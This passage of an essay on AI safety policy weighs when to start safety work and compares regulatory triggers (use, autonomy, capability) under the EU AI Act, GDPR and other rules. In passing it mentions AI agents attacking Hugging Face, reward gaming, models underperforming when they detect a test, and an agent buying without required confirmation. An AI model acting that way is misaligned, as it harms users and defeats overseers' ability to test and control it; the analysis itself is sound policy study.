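Institutions and habits also take years to build. Baum (2016) pointed out that computer science had less of a tradition of working with governments than biotechnology or nuclear engineering, which left governments with little capacity to make good policy on AI. Toby Ord recalls in *Broad timelines* (2026) that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, but governments would have had nobody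 to hire if work on it had begun only when they needed such people.

Weak systems also let organisations practise handling mistakes while the mistakes are small. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) attributes the safety of fields where errors are dangerous to their ways of reporting, contesting and recovering from mistakes, rather than to an absence of mistakes. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the right people. A company can learn to pass on warnings by running a system as limited as an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

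### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known argument against starting early. In a 2015 interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a longer passage quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". In a written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people haven't even landed on Mars yet.

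Ng's comparison applies only to research into future systems. He was claiming both that the danger is remote and that nobody could yet do anything useful about it. He did not mean this as a reason to ignore the faults of systems already in use. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports that he thought talk of evil robots was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

Ng's claim that the danger is remote, hundreds or thousands of years away, has become harder to defend. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner on how the meaning of "long timelines" has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, and thought it premature to work on controlling it. Many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about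 5. These forecasts could also be wrong, and none of them is about machines turning evil, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be evil or sentient to do harm.

His claim about usefulness has held up better. In 2015 nobody could have tested a monitor on agents that write out their reasoning, because there weren't any. But researchers could still describe problems in advance, as Amodei and colleagues did a year later when they wrote about systems that game their rewards. That was the right kind of behaviour to look for in the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the description alone didn't stop the attack.

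### Waiting until the problem is clearer

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, made a more careful case for waiting to work on existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or its future. He imagined someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI wasn't the main danger, that she had studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord called this difficulty in foreseeing which work will matter nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

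Ord thought other kinds of work were more valuable when done early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does learning skills that a person will use for the rest of her career. An hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through stages in order, though he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that the next decade should go mostly to setting direction and building up people and resources, with more specific research in the decades after that.

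That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's own schedule it is time for more specific research. His case for waiting is also weak when it comes to fixing existing problems, because the lender's directors don't need better foresight to help applicants they have already refused.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is itself a reason to do some specific work early. If the danger comes late, many other people will have had time to work on it. If it comes soon, only those already working can help. He compared human-level AI arriving within 20 years (S) with its arrival 20 to 70 years away (L). The value of a little extra work on the early case, relative to the late one, is

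*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

*p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work would be to that case, and *r* is the total work the problem will eventually receive. The last ratio is inverted because additional work has diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, going from 10 researchers to 20 might improve the chance of solving it about as much as going from 100 to 200, so one more researcher adds less to a larger group.

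Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early arrival seemed much less likely than late arrival, but work on it was still about three times as valuable. The estimates varied enormously, though, and the product ranged from 0.12 with the lowest figure for each ratio to 153 with the highest. When he assumed instead that work today attracts more work tomorrow, the medians made work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. He did not take either result at face value, but thought they showed that neither kind of work was worth vastly more than the other.

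By 2026 Ord was warning against waiting for certainty, because the evidence probably won't settle the question until there is time only for a hurried response. His median forecast for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. Because that range is so wide, he wants people to prepare for an early arrival without giving up projects that take five or ten years. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

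### Lessons that may not carry over

Research on today's systems could also be useless for stronger ones. Nanda and colleagues explained a tiny network by hand, but the same effort would explain very little of a large language model. Similarly, a test that works well on a simple rule may give misleading results on a model that can recognise the test.

Using several methods at once may not solve this. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in a thousand times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if the same thing defeats all three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that shared weaknesses are much more worrying than weaknesses specific to one method. A team that develops its safeguards on weak models might not notice that they all depend on the model being unable to recognise a test.

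Society also cannot avoid the difficulty by keeping only the weak systems that people already know how to handle. The same paper considers a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which could not have caused a catastrophe. It rejects the proposal because the benefits of better systems are so large that many developers would build them anyway.

Weak and strong systems seem to share some research problems. Baum's example is harmful side effects. People may want a drone to kill terrorists without harming civilians, and they may one day want a superintelligent stock trader to make trades without physically attacking anyone. In both cases, the machine could do harm while pursuing another goal. A solution for the drone might not work for the trader, but people who had never solved the problem for the drone probably couldn't solve it for the trader.

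Organisational work probably carries over best, because it depends less on how a system works inside. A bank that replaces a points rule with a language model can keep its appeals desk and the director responsible for refusals, though she will need new training and the bank may need new tests. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues similarly that research aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI, even if it proves premature, builds a community of researchers who could move to other problems.

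### A worked comparison

A simple calculation combines these considerations. Suppose that a unit of early work costs 1. It stays useful for later systems with probability *t*, and it also yields a present benefit *b*. The same work done late costs *c*, and arrives in time with probability *q*. If work that is useful when it is needed counts as a benefit of 1, and *b* is measured on the same scale, each unit of money buys *t* + *b* when spent early and *q*/*c* when spent late. Early work is therefore better if

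*t* + *b* > *q*/*c*

The figures below are invented. Except where the table gives another value, *t* is 0.4, *c* is 2 and *q* is 0.9.

| Kind of work | Early: *t* + *b* | Late: *q*/*c* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with no present use (*b* = 0) | 0.40 | 0.45 | Late |
| Research that helps a little now (*b* = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | Early |
| Research with no present use, when late work may miss the deadline (*q* = 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.30 | Early |
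| Research that helps a little now but rarely carries over (*t* = 0.04, *b* = 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.45 | Late |
| Repairing a system in use (*t* = 0.04, *b* = 1) | 1.04 | 0.45 | Early |

At the original values, a present benefit of just over 0.05 is enough to make early work the better choice. Ord guesses that specific research might have less than a tenth of its later value, which corresponds to a *t* below 0.045. The present benefit would then have to exceed 0.4. Repairing the lender's rule could easily provide that much benefit, even if nothing learned from it were ever useful again. The case for research that helps nobody today depends on *t*, the quantity people know least about.

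Saving money could also change the answer. Ord noted that money in ordinary investments might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. That would cancel out a doubling of the price and raise the value of late work from 0.45 to 0.9. With *t* at 0.4, early work would then need a present benefit of more than 0.5. This matters only if the danger is decades away, and a borrower who has been refused a loan can't wait for the lender's investments to grow.

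In practice, nobody has to spend the whole budget at once. If returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, doing some of each kind of work will usually be better than doing only one kind. The calculation also assumes that early work that doesn't carry over is merely wasted.

### When safety measures make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, argue that some AI safety measures could do more harm than good, and compare them to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The climber is four feet above the ground when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her get high enough for the fall to kill her, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

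1. A safety failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. If we provide a safety measure, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't provide the safety measure.

They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion few people will accept, and challenge readers to decide which premise to reject.

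Whether a safety measure that postpones failure is worth having depends largely on how certain failure is. Suppose that without the measure, a weak system kills 20,000 people, and that the measure postpones the failure until a stronger system kills 100,000. If failure is certain either way, the measure results in 80,000 more deaths. But if it also reduces the chance of any failure to below 20%, the expected number of deaths falls below 20,000, and the measure is worth having.

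A small yearly risk of failure makes failure almost certain eventually if the risk stays constant, but not if it shrinks fast enough. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure reaches 99% after about 460 years. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth of its value each year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 39%.

Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will improve faster than danger "Optimistic Optimism". They give three reasons to doubt it, which suggest that safety will be difficult but not that failure is certain. Safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Near-perfect safety needs increasingly precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. Even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the results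 will be worse the later this happens.

Others may accept that failure is coming and try to reduce the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same obstacles limit this approach, and that such measures can also postpone the failure. They make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock. Handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so providing them could be a very good idea.

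Another reply is that later failures matter too. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will be fifteen times deadlier, but 2,000 fewer people will die in total. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village, but answer that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that a good safety record might attract money and bring the worst disaster sooner. They admit that the overall effect is complicated.

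Researchers also disagree about whether disaster is likely at all. *AI Survival Stories*, a companion paper by some of the same philosophers, considers how humanity might survive AI. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that the companion paper does not show that extremely powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with people. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their challenges to the view that developers will succeed in giving AI human values. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines how the companion paper estimates the danger and separates risk from uncertainty. If nobody can put sensible probabilities on such events, that undermines both confident predictions of safety and the premise that failure is certain.

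A LessWrong forum reader who had only skimmed the paper objected that the main safety measure some people want is a pause in development, which is unlike the climber's chalk. A pause is more like persuading the climber to stay on the ground. The objection limits what the argument covers but doesn't refute it, and the paper mentions bans on some AI research as a possible consequence.

The argument applies poorly to explanation, responsibility and verification in ordinary decisions. Robodebt was harmful, but it doesn't meet the paper's definition of a failure. Cappelen and colleagues also exempt aircraft checklists, sterilised surgical instruments and labels on hospital medicines, because these don't obviously lead to greater danger later. A clear refusal letter is similar, since it doesn't make the lender's rule more powerful.

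Successful verification can lead an organisation to delegate more decisions to a system, which can increase the system's total errors even as its error rate falls. Suppose that testing helps a benefits office cut its system's wrongful denials from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, and the office then lets the system decide 30,000 claims instead of 10,000. The system's wrongful denials rise from 100 to 150. But if the caseworkers who used to decide the other 20,000 claims wrongly denied 1 in 100, they made 200 such mistakes, so the total falls from 300 to 150. The office would have made things worse only if its caseworkers had been very accurate, or if it had used the test results to justify handing over decisions that the test didn't cover.

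Unlike chalk, these measures also reveal failures while they are still small. A claimant who gets a proper explanation can spot the averaged income, an official who answers for the debts has a reason to investigate, and a sample of files shows how common the mistake is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that safety reviews assess whether a system improves or weakens an institution's ability to correct its errors. That is a better test here than how long the measure postpones the first failure.

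The danger is greater for research on very capable systems. Better ways of interpreting or steering a model may help its developer build a stronger one, and a reassuring result may persuade the developer to release it. Early safety work on such systems could resemble the chalk, but only if it does little to prevent or limit the eventual failure.

### Resilience instead of early restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep control of advanced AI, warn that early action could backfire in a different way. They think drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners had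 redesigned the buildings and the work around it, and its benefits were hard to see in productivity figures for nearly 40 years. They therefore think society will have time to adapt.

They want policy to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, and on reducing uncertainty about what AI is doing. They also expect governments to regulate new dangerous uses as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices that automated trading may have contributed to. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too sharply.

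Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow change partly on a survey of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these used decades-old statistics instead of modern machine learning, and they infer that safety concerns hold back new methods where mistakes have serious consequences. But the weak claim applies to old methods as much as new ones. Robodebt used arithmetic, and it reached hundreds of thousands of people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Epic's first sepsis model to show why adoption is slow, yet hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders tested it thoroughly.

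Someone who prefers resilience to restriction still has reason to start work on explanation, responsibility and verification early, because all three help an organisation find and correct its mistakes. A lender can postpone a decision about banning some future technology, but it can't set up an appeals desk in time for people it has already refused. Records, trained staff and a way to switch back to manual decisions also have to be in place before something goes wrong.

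Resilience is enough only if people can recover from the failure. An appeals process cannot undo a nuclear war started by a false alarm, so the computer scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative were right to object before anyone built it.

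## What should trigger safety duties: use, autonomy or capability

Appeals desks, audits and trained staff cost money, so many organisations will pay for them only if a rule requires it. Every such rule needs a trigger, which determines the systems it applies to. The trigger can be what people use the system for, how far it acts without review, or how capable it is. Choosing one means partly taking a side on whether safety problems depend on capability. A capability trigger suits the threshold view because it exempts every system below some level. A trigger based on use or autonomy suits the weak claim because it can cover a system with very little capability.

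### Rules that depend on use

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known use trigger. The European Commission says in its official overview, *AI Act*, that the law is needed partly because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. They may therefore struggle to tell whether it treated somebody unfairly over a job or a public benefit.

The Act imposes its main duties on systems for the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces part of that list, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, and systems used to assess creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Neither entry mentions how well the system performs. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system,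 override it and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the risks behind these duties: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. A system can pose any of these risks without being very capable.

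The list does require a little capability, however, because it covers only AI. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate its output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and the small lender's points rule would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although benefits and credit are on the list. The Act would be more likely to apply if the lender had let a program learn the points from the same spreadsheet of old loans, even if the applicants' scores hardly changed.

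The European Commission has published examples of what the list covers. A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision. A system that flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an applicant is high-risk if its answers influence the decision, but one that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age can be exempt. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance takes the same approach to hiring. The test is the system's actual influence, so an employer can't necessarily escape the duties by having a person formally decide.

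The exemptions are for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. Under the Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a provider that claims an exemption must document its own assessment and show it to the authorities on request. A system that profiles people is never exempt. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that summarises medical reports, provided that the case handler also reviews the relevant information in them. If the handler reads only the summaries, the system no longer meets that condition, but people outside the office are unlikely to find out.

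The usual objection to a list of uses is that it dates quickly. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. The 2026 amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after "nudification" apps had already spread.

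Listing high-risk uses also means drawing lines between similar cases. In the Commission's examples, a system that sets health insurance premiums counts as high-risk, but one that decides whether a claim is valid or how much to pay does not. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation may lose far more than one whose premium goes up. The Commission can add uses to the list, but usually only after somebody notices a harm. Still, a list is easy to apply, because a hospital or a bank knows what it bought a system for.

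### Rules that depend on autonomy

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a company needs the decision for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or she has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. The right to an explanation that the Austrian phone customer won in court applies to the same kind of decision.

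Article 22 of the GDPR sets no minimum level of capability, because the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data. If Robodebt's software had sent debt notices to people in Europe without human review, Article 22 would have applied, even though the software did only simple arithmetic.

The US Department of Defense uses autonomy to trigger safety duties for weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces start using it. Its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve every shot.

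The definition doesn't mention intelligence, but the directive excludes mines, which need almost no capability to attack whoever steps on them. The exclusion may be sensible because other rules govern mines. A weapon that finds and ranks targets counts as only semi-autonomous if an operator chooses among them, though Sparrow doubted this kind of human approval.

Both of these rules depend on whether a person takes part in a decision. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes counting how many actions an agent takes in a row before a person intervenes. The developer would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the maximum number it may take in a row without human intervention, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, the regulator would allow *T* consecutive actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of *T*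 − 1 actions carry very low risk.

An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them into 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five, and each extra step multiplies the number by 20. Nobody could test them all, so the regulator would have to rely on evidence from a sample, which might easily miss a rare dangerous combination. Osogami also has no solution for separate agents that end up working together by chance.

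Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He assumes that developers can exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, leaving only the danger from long combinations of actions. The assumption doesn't hold for a benefits office, where a single action can leave a family without money for food. His limit would therefore do nothing about the lender's points rule, which takes only one action per applicant.

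Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, so that they are stricter for an agent whose output is final than for one whose work a person checks. They also suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial into normal use. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Over 10,000 tasks it would fail 1,000 times. If a reviewer caught 95% of those failures, 50 would go uncorrected.

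They admit that this could backfire. Developers might improve an agent's scores without fixing the underlying faults, and a company might use high scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

### Review in name only

If safety duties apply only when nobody reviews a decision, the easiest way to avoid them is to have somebody appear to review it. A clerk who confirms 400 refusals in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each. If 5% of the refusals are wrong and she catches two of those 20, the other 18 applicants have effectively had their cases decided by a machine. The office can still cite the human signature on every file as evidence of review.

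European authorities have tried to prevent this. Under official guidelines on Article 22, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank employee's signature on the final decision therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

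These rulings help only if somebody finds out what the reviewer does. Her rate of agreement with the system isn't enough, since she might agree 99% of the time because it is right 99% of the time. A better test would be to add 20 refusals that are known to be wrong to her morning's files. If she stops only two of them, the office has delegated most of its decisions to the system, whatever its procedures require. The office would have to keep the planted refusals from reaching real applicants, and the reviewer would probably read more carefully if she knew which morning the test was on.

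Nominal review would also weaken Osogami's limit. Suppose an agent may take 50 actions before a person has to intervene, and a job needs 1,000. An employee could click "continue" 19 times without reading anything, and the agent would finish the job without exceeding its limit. A company may also be mistaken about how much review takes place. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, once made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get from the user.

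Autonomy is hard to measure even when nobody is trying to disguise it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale. Systems at the lowest level achieve objectives that people set, those at the middle level adapt to changes in their environment, and those at the highest level develop their own objectives. The paper contrasts this with a six-level scale for vehicles, on which the highest level means that no driver has to supervise. The lender's rule would be at the bottom of the three-level scale, because it only does what its programmer specified. If the vehicle scale were applied to lending, the rule would be at the top, because nobody supervises it. Legislators who required safeguards for "highly autonomous" systems would have to specify which sense they meant.

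### Rules that depend on capability

The AI Act also has a capability trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions. The law treats such a model as posing a systemic risk, one that could spread widely through society. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computing power as posing one.

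A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters in a model, *N*, by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, *D*:

FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. One advantage of this trigger is that a developer can calculate the estimate before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

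However, compute is a poor proxy for capability. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 had further training, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁵, so the presumption probably doesn't apply to it. The presumption does apply to the large Llama model, yet in the robot planning tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was far better than that model at producing workable plans.

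A model can gain ability by doing more calculation while it works on a problem. Osogami also considers limiting this calculation, but finds such a limit harder to define than one on training compute. Researchers know less about how this calculation affects ability, and several people can run the same agent at once. An agent can save its results for later use, so it is unclear where one run ends and another begins. It can also learn from its own solutions and then solve similar problems with very little calculation. Osogami still thinks training compute belongs in a wider set of rules.

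Some companies test directly for dangerous abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing the model two days later, but restricted access to its full hacking abilities.

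Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could seriously help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could do the same for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but also wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A judgement this close depends heavily on what counts as "novel" and "significant", and Anthropic is making that judgement about a model it wants to sell.

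These thresholds measure the danger more closely than compute does. But companies write them, run most of the tests and can change the rules. A model may also score below its ability when it detects a test. A duty that begins only at release can begin too late, as it would have for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The order in which European duties arrived

The EU has adopted all three triggers, but the duties did not start together.

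| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
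| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Article 22 has applied since 2018, long before the AI Act. The AI Act's bans on some uses took effect first, but its duties for developers of the most capable models began more than two years before a bank's duties for a credit-scoring system will. Lawmakers had planned a gap of only one year, but the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for credit, benefits and similar uses by 16 months. It also postponed those for regulated products by a year.

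The European Union gave practical reasons for the delay rather than arguing that weak systems were less dangerous. Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

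By then, developers of general-purpose models already had duties and a code of practice to guide them, although the Commission had not yet requested standards for those models, so missing standards can't fully explain the order. A handful of large developers is probably also easier to supervise than every bank, hospital and welfare office in Europe.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the dates had not changed by 20 November 2026. It advises companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates rather than tying them to when the standards are ready.

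A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the duties begin without meeting them. Systems for public authorities are exempt only temporarily. The rule gives suppliers a reason not to change old designs, including bad ones. It is also likely to favour simple systems, since a company may leave a scoring formula unchanged for ten years but update a language model every few months.

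### Four systems under the same rules

The table shows how these rules would apply to four systems if all were in use in Europe and every duty were already in force. The benefits formula is Robodebt's averaging, and the hospital score is like Epic's first sepsis model. None of the four is a weapon, so the Pentagon's directive doesn't apply.

| System | Use: EU high-risk rules | Autonomy: Article 22 | Autonomy: Osogami's limit | Capability: 10²⁵ FLOP |
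|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits-averaging formula | Probably not, because it isn't AI under the Act | Yes, unless a person really reviews each debt | No real effect, as each debt takes one step | No |
| Hospital risk score | Yes, probably as a medical device | Usually not, because staff decide on treatment | No real effect, as each score takes one step | No |
| Customer-service agent that can make refunds | No | Only if a refusal affects the customer seriously enough | Yes | Only the model's developer has duties, if the model is large enough |
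| Frontier coding agent | Usually not | Usually not, because it doesn't make decisions about people | Yes | Yes, for the model's developer |

No rule covers all four systems. The averaging formula did enormous harm in Australia, but only Article 22 clearly covers it, and even Article 22 could appear not to apply if a clerk signed every debt without reading it. If a member state authorised the debts by law, Article 22 would allow them with suitable safeguards, so claimants' protection would depend on how good those safeguards were.

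The hospital score shows another weakness of autonomy triggers. Staff seem to make the decisions, but they can't review an alert that never came. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would benefit more from a duty to prove that the model is accurate than from a right to human review.

The compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models. A developer may have excellent tests for whether its coding agent can attack a power grid, but those tests don't measure whether the same model will refund the right customers in a shop. The shop that connects the model to its payment system has no duty under the compute threshold to check for the kind of mistaken refunds that Rabanser and colleagues observed. The EU's transparency rule requires only that customers know they are dealing with AI.

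The rules don't properly cover the refund agent because its danger comes mainly from its authority. Osogami's limit comes closest to measuring that authority, but it counts permitted actions rather than money, so it would treat an agent that may refund $50 the same as one that may refund $5,000. A rule could instead require testing and a responsible manager once a system can move more than a certain amount of money without review. It would have to count the total as well as each payment, since an agent that wrongly pays $50 to 2,000 customers costs the shop $100,000 without exceeding its limit on any single refund.
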